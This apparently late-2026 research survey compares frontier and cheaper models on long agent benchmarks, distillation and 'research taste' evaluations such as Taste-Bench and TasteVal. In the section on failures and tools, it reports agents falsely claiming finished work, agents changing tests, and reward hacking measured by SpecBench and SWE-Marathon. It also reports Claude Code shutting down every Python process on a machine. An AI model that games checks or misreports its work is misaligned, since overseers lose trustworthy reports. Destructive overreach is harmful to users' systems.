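| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 6.7 | 27.0 | $221 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 | 11.7 | 27.8 | $168 |
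| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.5 | 11.7 | 27.8 | $73 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8 | 4.2 | 20.3 | $29 |

Opus leads Sonnet by about 14 points at both the first and fifth levels of the exam, and Sol leads Luna by 7.5 points at both. The ratio between pass rates changes much more. Luna passes almost nine-tenths as many tasks as Sol at the first level but only about a third as many at the fifth. For a developer who pays for repeated attempts, the ratio matters more than the gap in points. Luna costs about a sixth as much as Sol, though, so it is still cheaper per success at the hardest level. Terra matches Sol overall at less than half the cost.

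More effort can close some of the gap, but it raises the cost. In a second trial, Sonnet's overall score rose to 40.2 percent, close to Opus's first result. That trial used a billion tokens and cost $506, more than Opus had cost.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models three hours on each of 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved the most, at 48.1 percent. With credit for partial progress, Astra averaged 0.54 and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.53 on 47 tasks drawn almost entirely from an earlier edition. About half of those 47 tasks involve repairing a broken data-analysis program. At list prices, Astra cost about $397 per task across the benchmark, and Flash cost about $10.

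The models may score almost equally on those tasks mainly because they all fail many of them. The tasks include 20 of the 24 that no model solved, and 12 of those 24 were repair tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that sustained debugging is the main difficulty. On the other 30 tasks, where agents had to rebuild a program from examples of its behaviour, Astra averaged 0.93 and no model from outside OpenAI exceeded 0.71.

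Time limits also affect how the models rank. Astra's median successful run took 24 minutes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 141. V4 Pro came eighth with a three-hour limit but would have come 13th with a one-hour limit. Short tests can therefore underrate cheaper models that reach the answer slowly. They can also overrate cheaper models that make more mistakes.

### What distillation keeps in small agents

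Few of the models above have a known teacher, but *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) documents both teacher and students. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the students were four smaller models from the same family. The students learned from records of the teacher thinking, running code or searching an encyclopaedia, and reading the result. The training tasks were 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems.

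The table gives average scores on eight tests of factual and mathematical reasoning, before and after distillation. The last two columns show the scores after distillation on two of those tests, one with questions that require linking two facts and the other three. Neither test was used to train the students.

| Model (parameters) | Average before | Average after | Two-fact questions | Three-fact questions |
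|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32 billion | 46.0 | – | 49.8 | 25.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 36.5 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| Student, 3 billion | 21.2 | 36.6 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 7.9 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 9.2 |
| Student, 0.5 billion | 1.8 | 21.9 | 31.2 | 5.6 |

Distillation helped most where the student could barely work as an agent before training. But smaller students fell further behind the teacher when a question needed three facts instead of two. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 91 percent of the teacher's score on two-fact questions and 77 percent on three-fact questions, while the 0.5-billion-parameter student kept 63 percent and 22 percent. This pattern is what we would expect if errors compound across steps, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

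The students' scores after distillation reflect extra help that the teacher didn't get. At each step, the student wrote eight versions of its next action, threw out those whose code failed to run, and took the most common result among the rest. This added about two points for the students with 3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters and almost nothing for the one with 7 billion.

Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025, later at ACL 2026), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train a 0.5-billion-parameter student to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. RL alone worked poorly because a model this small rarely finds the right answer, and wrong answers earn no reward to learn from. They first trained the student on the teacher's correct answers. They then used RL with a reward for each correct answer and, for each wrong one, a penalty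 that grew with the student's distance from the teacher. They report that the student beat its teacher on several of the seven question sets they tested.

These tasks are very short by research standards. Kang and colleagues allowed at most five steps, and Kotoge and colleagues' questions take one or a few searches. Neither experiment tested how the student performs when a mistake affects hours of later work.

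In a test closer to long work, Huang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on 1,272 runs by the six models they had tested on their deep tasks. Its score rose from 2.6 to 4.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4 to 9.1 percent on an easier related benchmark. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports a score of 88.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though possibly with different software around the model. Distillation improved the small model but left it far from able to do the work. More and longer examples might help. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports better results on long tasks after lengthening the average training record from about 59,000 tokens to 85,000.

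### A day of research with frontier agents

Frontier agents also struggle when the task is research itself. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built the five tasks in *ResearchGym* from AI papers recognized at 2025 conferences. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the older methods, or baselines, along with the data and the scoring programs. The agent had to invent a method, run the experiments and beat the baselines. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to different data.

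An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours, one chip and $10 of model use per run. On average it completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks. A sub-task counted as complete if the agent produced a valid result, good or bad. The agent beat the strongest baseline in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run, where the task was to explain a model's predictions about time series, it also beat the original paper's method.

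GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025, so these results can't be explained by the use of a cheap model. With twice the time and money, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 62.6 percent of the sub-tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43.2 percent, which is better but still not good. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and a cheap model from late 2026 may well do better than GPT-5 did.

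More time didn't help GPT-5, whose results stopped improving after about nine hours. A further 12 hours and $10 on its best runs went mostly on retries. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the method they had removed, completion rose from 26.5 to 56.2 percent, but the agent still beat none of the baselines. They concluded that carrying out an idea limited the agent more than having one, though the rise in completion makes the evidence more mixed.

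Garikaparthi and colleagues' records of the runs show seven recurring failures. The table pairs each failure with a remedy that seems plausible, though they did not test most of these remedies.

| Failure | What the agents did | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Built on a method without first reproducing the baseline | A compulsory baseline run |
| Short-sighted tuning | Adjusted settings when the approach itself was wrong | Better judgment |
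| Unfair comparisons | Changed several things at once, or changed the test | A locked evaluation script |
| Settling too early | Kept patching the first approach that ran | Different starting ideas for different agents |
| Poor use of time | Started expensive runs before checking that the code worked | Short trial runs and a reserved hour for scoring |
| Lost parallel experiments | Forgot what they had tried and what was still running | A scheduler and an automatic log |
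| Overloaded context | Filled their memory with program output, then called tools wrongly | Filters that pass on only the important lines |

Running more copies of one model would not stop it from settling on a method too early. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on one task and found that every run proposed a variation of the same method.

### Which failures get worse, and which tools help

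A cheaper model probably makes more mistakes that a computer can detect, such as writing code that doesn't run. Kang and colleagues found more of these errors in smaller student models, and their voting method removed many of them. Running the code catches such mistakes immediately and uses only a few more cheap tokens.

Small models also tend to stop searching too soon. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the larger students searched more often, while the smaller ones often relied on the first document they found even when it lacked the answer. In debugging, the equivalent mistake is accepting the first explanation of a fault. Requiring the agent to reproduce the fault before its fix and try to reproduce it again afterward would catch some of these mistakes.

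Agents claim to have finished when they haven't, whatever the price of the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, the software that connects the model to the computer, called the harness, checked every claim and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. Runs that never succeeded produced 92 percent of the false claims. GPT-6 Astra made an average of 24 false claims per failed task, while some cheaper models made between 3 and 14.

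That remedy works only if the agent can't fool the check. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the tests without doing what they are meant to verify. Reward hacking increased with the size of the program the agent had to write and decreased as models became more capable. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, with a great deal of scatter. Cheaper models on long tasks are therefore the most prone to reward hacking, and they need hidden tests more than frontier models do. But *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long software tasks, found reward hacking in 13.8 percent of attempts even by leading coding agents.

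Some of the failures in ResearchGym should be easy to prevent. Claude Code once waited eight hours for a training run that had crashed. It noticed that the log had stopped changing but concluded that the output was delayed. Another time, it tried to clear up duplicate programs by shutting down every Python process on the machine, including its own. Whichever model was running, a simple monitor could have caught the crash, and tighter permissions could have blocked the shutdown.

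Tools that an agent has to choose and operate may not help. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a way to run experiments in parallel, completion fell to 11.2 percent. In one run, GPT-5 launched three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. A cheaper model would probably be even worse at using such a tool, so it should gain more from checks that run automatically. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), it is still an open question how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

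An agent can't use a test to decide whether to abandon a method after six hours of poor results, or whether to spend another day investigating a strange number. These decisions depend on research taste, and a cheaper model that makes them badly may need help from a stronger one.

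## Research taste in frontier and cheaper models

When an experiment is going badly, an agent can keep adjusting its method or switch to another, and it often learns which choice was right only after hours of further work. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this wait by searching records of old agent runs for points where two directions were open and the rest of the record showed which one had worked out better. They published the resulting 502 choices as Taste-Bench in September 2026.

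### Choices with a known outcome

Pan and colleagues found 172 of the choices by comparing pairs of attempts at the same task in which the agents took different directions and one succeeded. The other 330 come from single runs in which an agent took one direction, hit a failure and recovered by taking another. The model being tested reads the task and the record up to the decision, then picks between two short descriptions of what to do next.

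One question concerns a language model with a corrupted embedding table, the numbers that represent each token. The corruption raised the model's loss from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent could retrain only the table or keep testing ways to rescale the corrupted numbers. Retraining reduced the loss to 7.38, while the best rescaling reduced it only to 10.15.

The 390 engineering questions come from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents working on hard software tasks. The other 112 are about AI research and come from transcripts that METR published of older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

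GPT-5.6 Sol read the records and proposed the questions, and four other models checked them. The four models first saw only the two options, and Pan and colleagues dropped any question that all four answered correctly, since its wording gave the answer away. The models then read the full record, including the outcome, and Pan and colleagues kept a question only if all four agreed with its label. About one in nine of the 4,657 candidates survived. Two people also reviewed a sample of 100 questions and, after reading what had happened, agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference.

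Models often favour an option because of its position, so each question appears twice with the order swapped, and a model gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The headline score gives equal weight to research and engineering.

| Model | Score (%) | Engineering (%) | Research (%) | Counting each order separately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
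| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0 | 43.6 | 54.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.3 | 38.5 | 48.2 | 54.9 |

Sol scored highest of the 14 models that Pan and colleagues tested, almost 11 points above Luna, the cheapest model in its family. Opus scored about 4 points above Sonnet. Comparisons within a family are safer than comparisons between companies, which could be biased because a GPT model wrote the questions and GPT agents produced the engineering runs. Even within a family, scores on the research part are imprecise, because each question counts for almost a point.

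Part of the gap comes from inconsistency, because the cheaper models change their answers more often when the options swap places. Luna changed its answer on 99 questions and Sol on 54, while Sonnet changed on 89 and Opus on 51. When each order of the options counts separately, Sonnet does as well as Opus, and Sol's lead over Luna shrinks from 10.7 points to 6.3. A developer could catch these inconsistencies cheaply by asking a small model both ways and treating a changed answer as unreliable.

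The 25 percent baseline is low for the larger models because they answer consistently. A model that picked an option at random and kept it when the order changed would score 50 percent. Sol gave the same answer both times on 448 of the 502 questions, so its 59.7 percent is a modest result.

Coding skill only roughly predicts Taste-Bench scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks 5th of 11 models on SWE-bench Verified but 10th on Taste-Bench, while GPT-5.5 ranks 8th and 2nd. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.63, but with so few models the 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89. Even so, a developer who chose a cheap research model by its coding score could easily get one with poor judgment.

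Pan and colleagues left three models out of that comparison because more than 9 percent of their answers were unreadable. Two of them, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, are small models. Mini gave 112 unreadable answers out of 1,004, and Nano gave 93. Unreadable answers count as wrong, so the two models' scores of 40.1 and 36.6 percent probably understate their judgment. On the research questions, Mini scored 54.5 percent, the same as Luna.

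### When the evidence lies far ahead

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by how much of the work after the decision an observer would need to see to know the right choice. For 158 questions, the record already contained a decisive fact. For 219, an observer could work out the answer from hints. The next step would settle another 56, and the remaining 69 would take more work, such as a finished test or a longer investigation.

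| Model | Fact in the record (%) | Hints in the record (%) | Next step (%) | More work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7 | 57.5 | 44.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.4 | 48.9 | 41.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.7 | 43.8 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.9 | 45.7 | 35.7 | 26.1 |
| Average of 14 models | 62.3 | 42.9 | 31.5 | 21.0 |

The larger models are better mostly at reading the evidence they already have. When the answer depends on work nobody has done yet, Sonnet beats Opus by one question and Sol beats Luna by five. A cheaper model does only slightly worse on these choices because the frontier model also makes them badly.

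Scores around 20 percent are so far below 50 that the models probably preferred the worse direction most of the time. The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark may partly explain this. In 45 of the 69 hardest questions, a capable agent had already chosen wrongly, and the new model may make the same mistake. They also dropped the questions that all four checkers could answer from the wording, which removed many cases where the first impression was right. All of these models would do better in ordinary research, where many decisions are easy.

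Longer thinking made almost no difference to scores across all the questions. Sol scored 56.2 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 56.0 at its highest. Luna went from 43.4 percent with no reasoning to 45.6 with the most, which is within the noise. On the research questions alone, though, Luna rose from 43.8 to 54.5 percent, a gain of twelve questions, so a cheap model may benefit from thinking longer about research.

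These reruns also help correct for uneven settings in the main comparison, which ran Sol at a very high reasoning setting and Terra and Luna at their defaults. When Sol and Luna both ran at the maximum, Sol still led by about 10 points. The gap may not be permanent, since Pan and colleagues also trained a small model to judge these choices much better.

### Taste measured in chip time

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, uses the compute multiplier to measure how much a bad choice matters, which Taste-Bench doesn't do. It has eight tasks, such as choosing training data, training small language models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web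 text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection does well in all nine.

The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. The coder, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on an Nvidia H100 chip and reports the numbers without interpreting them. A third model screens each description and rejects it if it goes into coding details or is so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions. The researcher has 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time, and its thinking uses no chip time. It sees its score on one set of data, but the result that counts comes from a hidden set.

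Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field. At least two then attempted each task with the same coder and limits, and without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

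The compute multiplier is based on scores rescaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's final solution gets 1. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, a model's final score is 1.5.

1. Take the final score of the weaker run. Here that is the expert's, which is 1.
2. Charge the weaker run for its whole budget, 40 hours.
3. Find when the stronger run first reached that score. The model got there after 20 hours.
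4. Divide the expert's hours by the model's. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

A model weaker than the expert gets a multiplier below 1. If the model had finished at 0.6, a score the expert passed after 8 hours, its multiplier would have been 8/40, or 0.2. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over attempts and then over tasks. A single baseline can't distinguish between models that are all far below it or all well above it, so they compare very old models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results to the human scale.

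They also report a simpler measure, the final score on the rescaled range, which ignores the time taken. The model in the example gets 1.5 on this measure.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
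| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 (0.04–0.19) | 0.23 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.01 (0.00–0.03) | 0.09 |

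Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the human experts. The intervals are wide mostly because results differ from task to task, sometimes by orders of magnitude. An unlucky choice of tasks would shift all the models' results in the same direction, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's result.

The best models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The final score has not accelerated in this way, and has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

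The two measures can disagree because a run's score tends to climb quickly at first and slowly later, so a small improvement in the final score can take many hours. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 had similar final scores, 1.01 and 1.14, but their multipliers were 0.84 and 2.30. The multiplier matters to a developer short of chips, but for one that can let experiments run longer, the gap between a good open-weight model and the frontier is much smaller than the multipliers suggest.

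### Open-weight models and frontier models that think less

Jaffe and Sherburn tested no model from the cheaper lines of the closed families, such as Sonnet, Terra or Luna. The best evidence on cheaper models therefore comes from two open-weight models by Chinese developers, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. GLM 5.3 matches GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6, but its multiplier is about a quarter of Opus 5.5's. On a trend that doubles every three months, GLM 5.3 is about six months behind Opus 5.5, and Kimi K3 is about seven. Uncertainty in the trend alone gives GLM 5.3 a range of about three to ten months.

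Having a quarter of the frontier model's multiplier is a serious handicap for an automated researcher. If GLM 5.3 needs a fifth as many chips per researcher as Opus 5.5, the break-even formula from the opening section implies that switching to it would speed up research only when the researchers themselves use more than about 78 percent of the chips. For Kimi K3, the threshold is about 84 percent. These shares are only a rough guide, given the formula's limits and the uncertainty in the multipliers, but they suggest that a model several months behind on taste is a poor replacement for the frontier model wherever experiments take most of the compute.

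A developer can also save tokens by having the frontier model think less. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.29 at its maximum reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 0.58 at low. At low effort, it was about as good a researcher as GLM 5.3 or GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead required Opus 5 to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, its multiplier rose to 2.11, close to that of Opus 5.5.

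The tasks differ enough to explain why more thinking helped on TasteVal but not on Taste-Bench. A model answering a Taste-Bench question has a fixed record, and thinking can't supply evidence missing from it. A TasteVal researcher gets new results after every experiment and has time to study them. When Opus 5 had to keep thinking, it searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in, and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. So a cheaper model with a small token budget may lose much of the judgment it would show with a large one.

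The weaker models also ran out of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found that o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of its first working solution. 21 percent of GPT-5's runs still improved after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's. But Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to see how much the result varied by chance. The strongest human researchers measured that variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

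TasteVal's tasks come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for checking. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, so both dropped by more than half. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the results give no sign that a vague goal hurts a weaker model more.

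### Proposing experiments and predicting their results

Both benchmarks give models a question to work on, but *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) had them come up with their own experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. For each experiment, the model set a threshold in advance and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked each set of five by how much the experiments deserved pursuing. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then ran every experiment, so a weak model's coding couldn't affect how its ideas turned out. Three models audited the results.

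The two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, did much worse than the four larger ones. The auditors judged about three in five of the larger models' experiments to be sound, valuable and new, and about one in five of the smaller models'. Luna's experiments were sound as often as those of GPT-6.1 Sol, but reviewers learned something clear about the hypothesis from only 38 percent of Luna's sound experiments, compared with 74 percent of Sol's. An experiment that runs properly but doesn't settle the question wastes more than a crash, because it uses up the chip time and leaves the researcher no wiser. Part of the difference may again come from Luna being a version older.

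Working in a team helped the smaller models most. In each team, two copies of a model drafted experiments, a third criticised them, and a fourth picked the final five. The average number of good experiments out of five rose from 0.7 to 2.0 for Luna, from 0.1 to 1.0 for Muse Spark, and from 3.0 to 3.7 for Sol. Because most of the money went on running the experiments, a Luna team cost no more than a single Luna, and Luna's low price saved little. Per $100 spent, a Luna team produced 25 good experiments and a Sol team 28.

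The size of the model mattered less for originality. Reviewers looked for experiments that went beyond the paper and that few researchers would have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each produced 42 such experiments out of 70. Luna produced 13, more than Claude Opus 5.5 (10) or Claude Fable 5.1 (7). The two Claude models stayed closer to the paper, and their experiments passed the thresholds the models had set about twice as often as those of Astra and Sol.

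Forecasting skill saves compute because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Kanke had all six models forecast each other's experiments and scored them by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The four larger models scored between 0.179 and 0.192, while the two smaller ones, Muse Spark and Luna, scored 0.205 and 0.216. Always predicting the average pass rate would have scored 0.240. The smaller models were only slightly better than that baseline, though no model beat it by a wide margin.

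Jaffe and Sherburn found slow progress on a similar skill. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given the earlier experiments in each run. Always predicting the run's best score so far gives an error of 0.561, and chance variation keeps the error from going below about 0.211. Models have closed about half of that gap, and their error is falling by about 0.05 a year. The rapid growth in the compute multiplier since December 2025 evidently came from something other than better predictions of this kind.

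Models are also poor at picking the best of their own ideas. In Kanke's study, a model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, against 20 percent for a random pick. The experiment it had written down first was their favourite about as often. Models tended to list the obvious ideas first and then rank them in roughly the order they had listed them.

All the quality ratings in Kanke's study came from models, two of which were also being tested. Kanke checked the auditors by planting a defect in copies of ten experiments, and they caught eight without flagging any of the originals. The study had no human comparison, and each model tried each set-up only once. The large gap between the bigger and smaller models is probably real, but the finer rankings could easily change in a second run.

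### Judging other people's research

Two other benchmarks test how well models judge research that people have proposed or published. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored 300 published papers in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. In the only clear comparison between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and the larger Qwen3.7-Max essentially tied, with 47.6 and 47.7 out of 100 when both had tools for looking up citation data.

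That tie is weak evidence about automated AI research. The correct answers come from a formula that gives 29.5 percent of its weight to citations, 15.3 percent to the journal's standing and 10.1 percent to the size and international spread of the team, so a model with the right lookup tools can do well without judging whether the idea was good. On the parts of the formula meant to capture new ideas, models' scores barely correlated with the correct answers, with or without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on Taste-Bench, scored only 10.6 with the tools because it rated most papers far too low.

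Anthropic's TASTE study (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is closer to the decisions a research manager makes. It had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with expert ratings. Kanke describes the models' agreement with the experts as little better than chance. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the experts' preferences are themselves predictions, since nobody had carried out the proposals to see which was better.

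### Choosing which problems matter

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can choose problems worth solving. Taste-Bench supplies two directions, and TasteVal supplies a problem with a score attached. Kanke comes closest, because the models pick their own questions, but each question starts from a paper that somebody else selected. Every experiment also ran regardless of its rank, so a bad choice had no consequences for the model. A direct test would have to compare the problem a researcher chose with the ones it passed over, and the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

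Jaffe and Sherburn accept that this part of taste could be improving more slowly than the part they measure. So far, developers seem to have left the choice of problems to people. Kanke notes that when METR assessed four frontier companies in early 2026, it saw no sign that any of them let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget. As long as people make those decisions, a cheaper model's weakness at choosing problems does no harm. A developer that wanted to let a model choose would have no measurement of whether the frontier model was any better at it than a cheap one.

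## Whether research judgment can be learned by imitation

Distillation trains a student model on text its teacher wrote, so it can pass on good research judgment only if that judgment shows up in the text. One argument against using distilled models as researchers is that most good judgment never gets written down.

### What finished work leaves out

The argument's premise is that research taste is tacit knowledge, a skill people can use but can't fully put into words. When a researcher picks one experiment out of five, the record shows the one she ran but rarely the other four or her reasons for rejecting them. A student model trained on such records can make similar choices in similar situations, but it can't tell whether a choice was far better than the alternatives, slightly better, or a mistake that nobody noticed. If a company shows only a summary of the teacher model's reasoning, the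 student also loses the reasons that the teacher did write down.

A developer that distills its own frontier model can also see all of the teacher's reasoning and its probabilities, which show how close the other options came. But those probabilities are for the next token, while a research direction takes a sentence or a paragraph to describe. They also show only the teacher's preferences, which could be wrong.

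To see how much finished papers omit, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, searched about 15,000 papers from four years of the AI conference NeurIPS for projects with published code and its Git history, a log of every saved change. They found 599 with enough detail. A language model grouped the changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as trying a new design or adding a comparison. By the end of the logs, the projects' researchers had abandoned 11.5 percent of these decisions and replaced another 12.1 percent.

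Gong and colleagues then tested whether the omitted material was useful. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, the first one to three decisions from other projects and asked it to predict the next decision. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for how similar it was to what the researchers did.

| Help given to the model | Average score (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
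| Guidelines drawn from finished papers | 1.33 |
| Guidelines drawn from decision records, with the order shuffled | 1.35 |
| Guidelines drawn from decision records in the right order | 1.62 |

The finished papers didn't help on average, and the decision records helped only in the right order. This supports the tacit-knowledge argument, but it also suggests developers can get around the problem by recording how research unfolds. Training on the records helped as well. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.20 after imitating them and 1.51 after further reinforcement learning that rewarded decisions like those in the records.

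These scores don't measure good judgment. A model gets full marks for predicting a decision that the researchers later regretted. Git history also doesn't record options that researchers rejected before writing any code.

### Imitating style and imitating skill

In 2023, several groups trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they had nearly caught up with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

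But on tests of knowledge and coding, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, no matter how much ChatGPT text they had trained on. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. One student explained a reinforcement-learning method with the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT, but got the content completely wrong.

A student model could easily learn to write research proposals that state a hypothesis, list the controls and set a stopping rule, yet not learn to choose better hypotheses. Readers might not notice until the results came in.

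Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question, the models came close to ChatGPT on that type. The researchers concluded that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take a far larger and more varied dataset, and that starting from a stronger model would help more than further imitation.

Reasoning distillation later made imitation look much more promising. DeepSeek's R1 wrote out its steps, so its students learned from the working as well as the answers, and a program could check the answers to many of the problems. On a hard mathematics exam, the largest student far outscored a model of the same size trained by trial and error without a teacher. This is consistent with the 2023 result on narrow imitation, because the students were trained on many worked examples of the kind of problem in the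 test. Research decisions are harder to learn this way because nobody can check a choice of direction at the time and there are few recorded examples. Even four years of a major conference yielded only 13,271 decisions.

### Copying a rater's preferences

A developer can supply the missing alternatives by showing a teacher several options at once and recording its ratings. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIGER* with 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests that people had submitted to an idea-generating service. Two PhD researchers and three models from the cheaper lines (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated every idea. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on that rater's ratings for 320 requests. They tested how often the model ordered two ideas from the other 80 requests the same way as the rater, which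 guessing would do about half the time.

| Rater | Trained on the rater's own ratings (%) | Trained on another model's ratings (%) | Trained on another PhD researcher's ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4 | 76.0–76.8 | 59.9–67.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.9 | 83.6–91.3 | 60.3–71.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 82.7–90.7 | 60.0–71.7 |
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6 | 54.4–67.1 | 74.7 |
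| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0 | 45.8–62.0 | 74.6 |

A student model learned to predict most of another model's preferences about new ideas from a few hundred sets of ratings, which weakens the claim that taste is too tacit to copy. But models' ratings predicted people's ratings poorly, and students trained on models' ratings sometimes did little better than guessing at people's preferences. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because those students also read a literature review that the others did not. Even so, a student that copies a model's taste probably also copies its disagreements with human researchers, and nobody has checked which side was right.

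Gu and colleagues also used these predictors to train an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas that a particular rater would like. The three model raters preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model, in 57 to 68 percent of comparisons. The two PhD researchers preferred them in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. This is weak evidence, since a rater choosing at random would prefer them at least 19 times in 30 about one time in ten.

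Removing the general quality checks hurt the system more than removing the predictor of the rater's taste. With Terra as the judge, the full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against a version without checks for qualities like novelty and feasibility, and 51 of 76 against a version without the taste predictor. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so it's unknown whether the small model's proposals would have led to good research.

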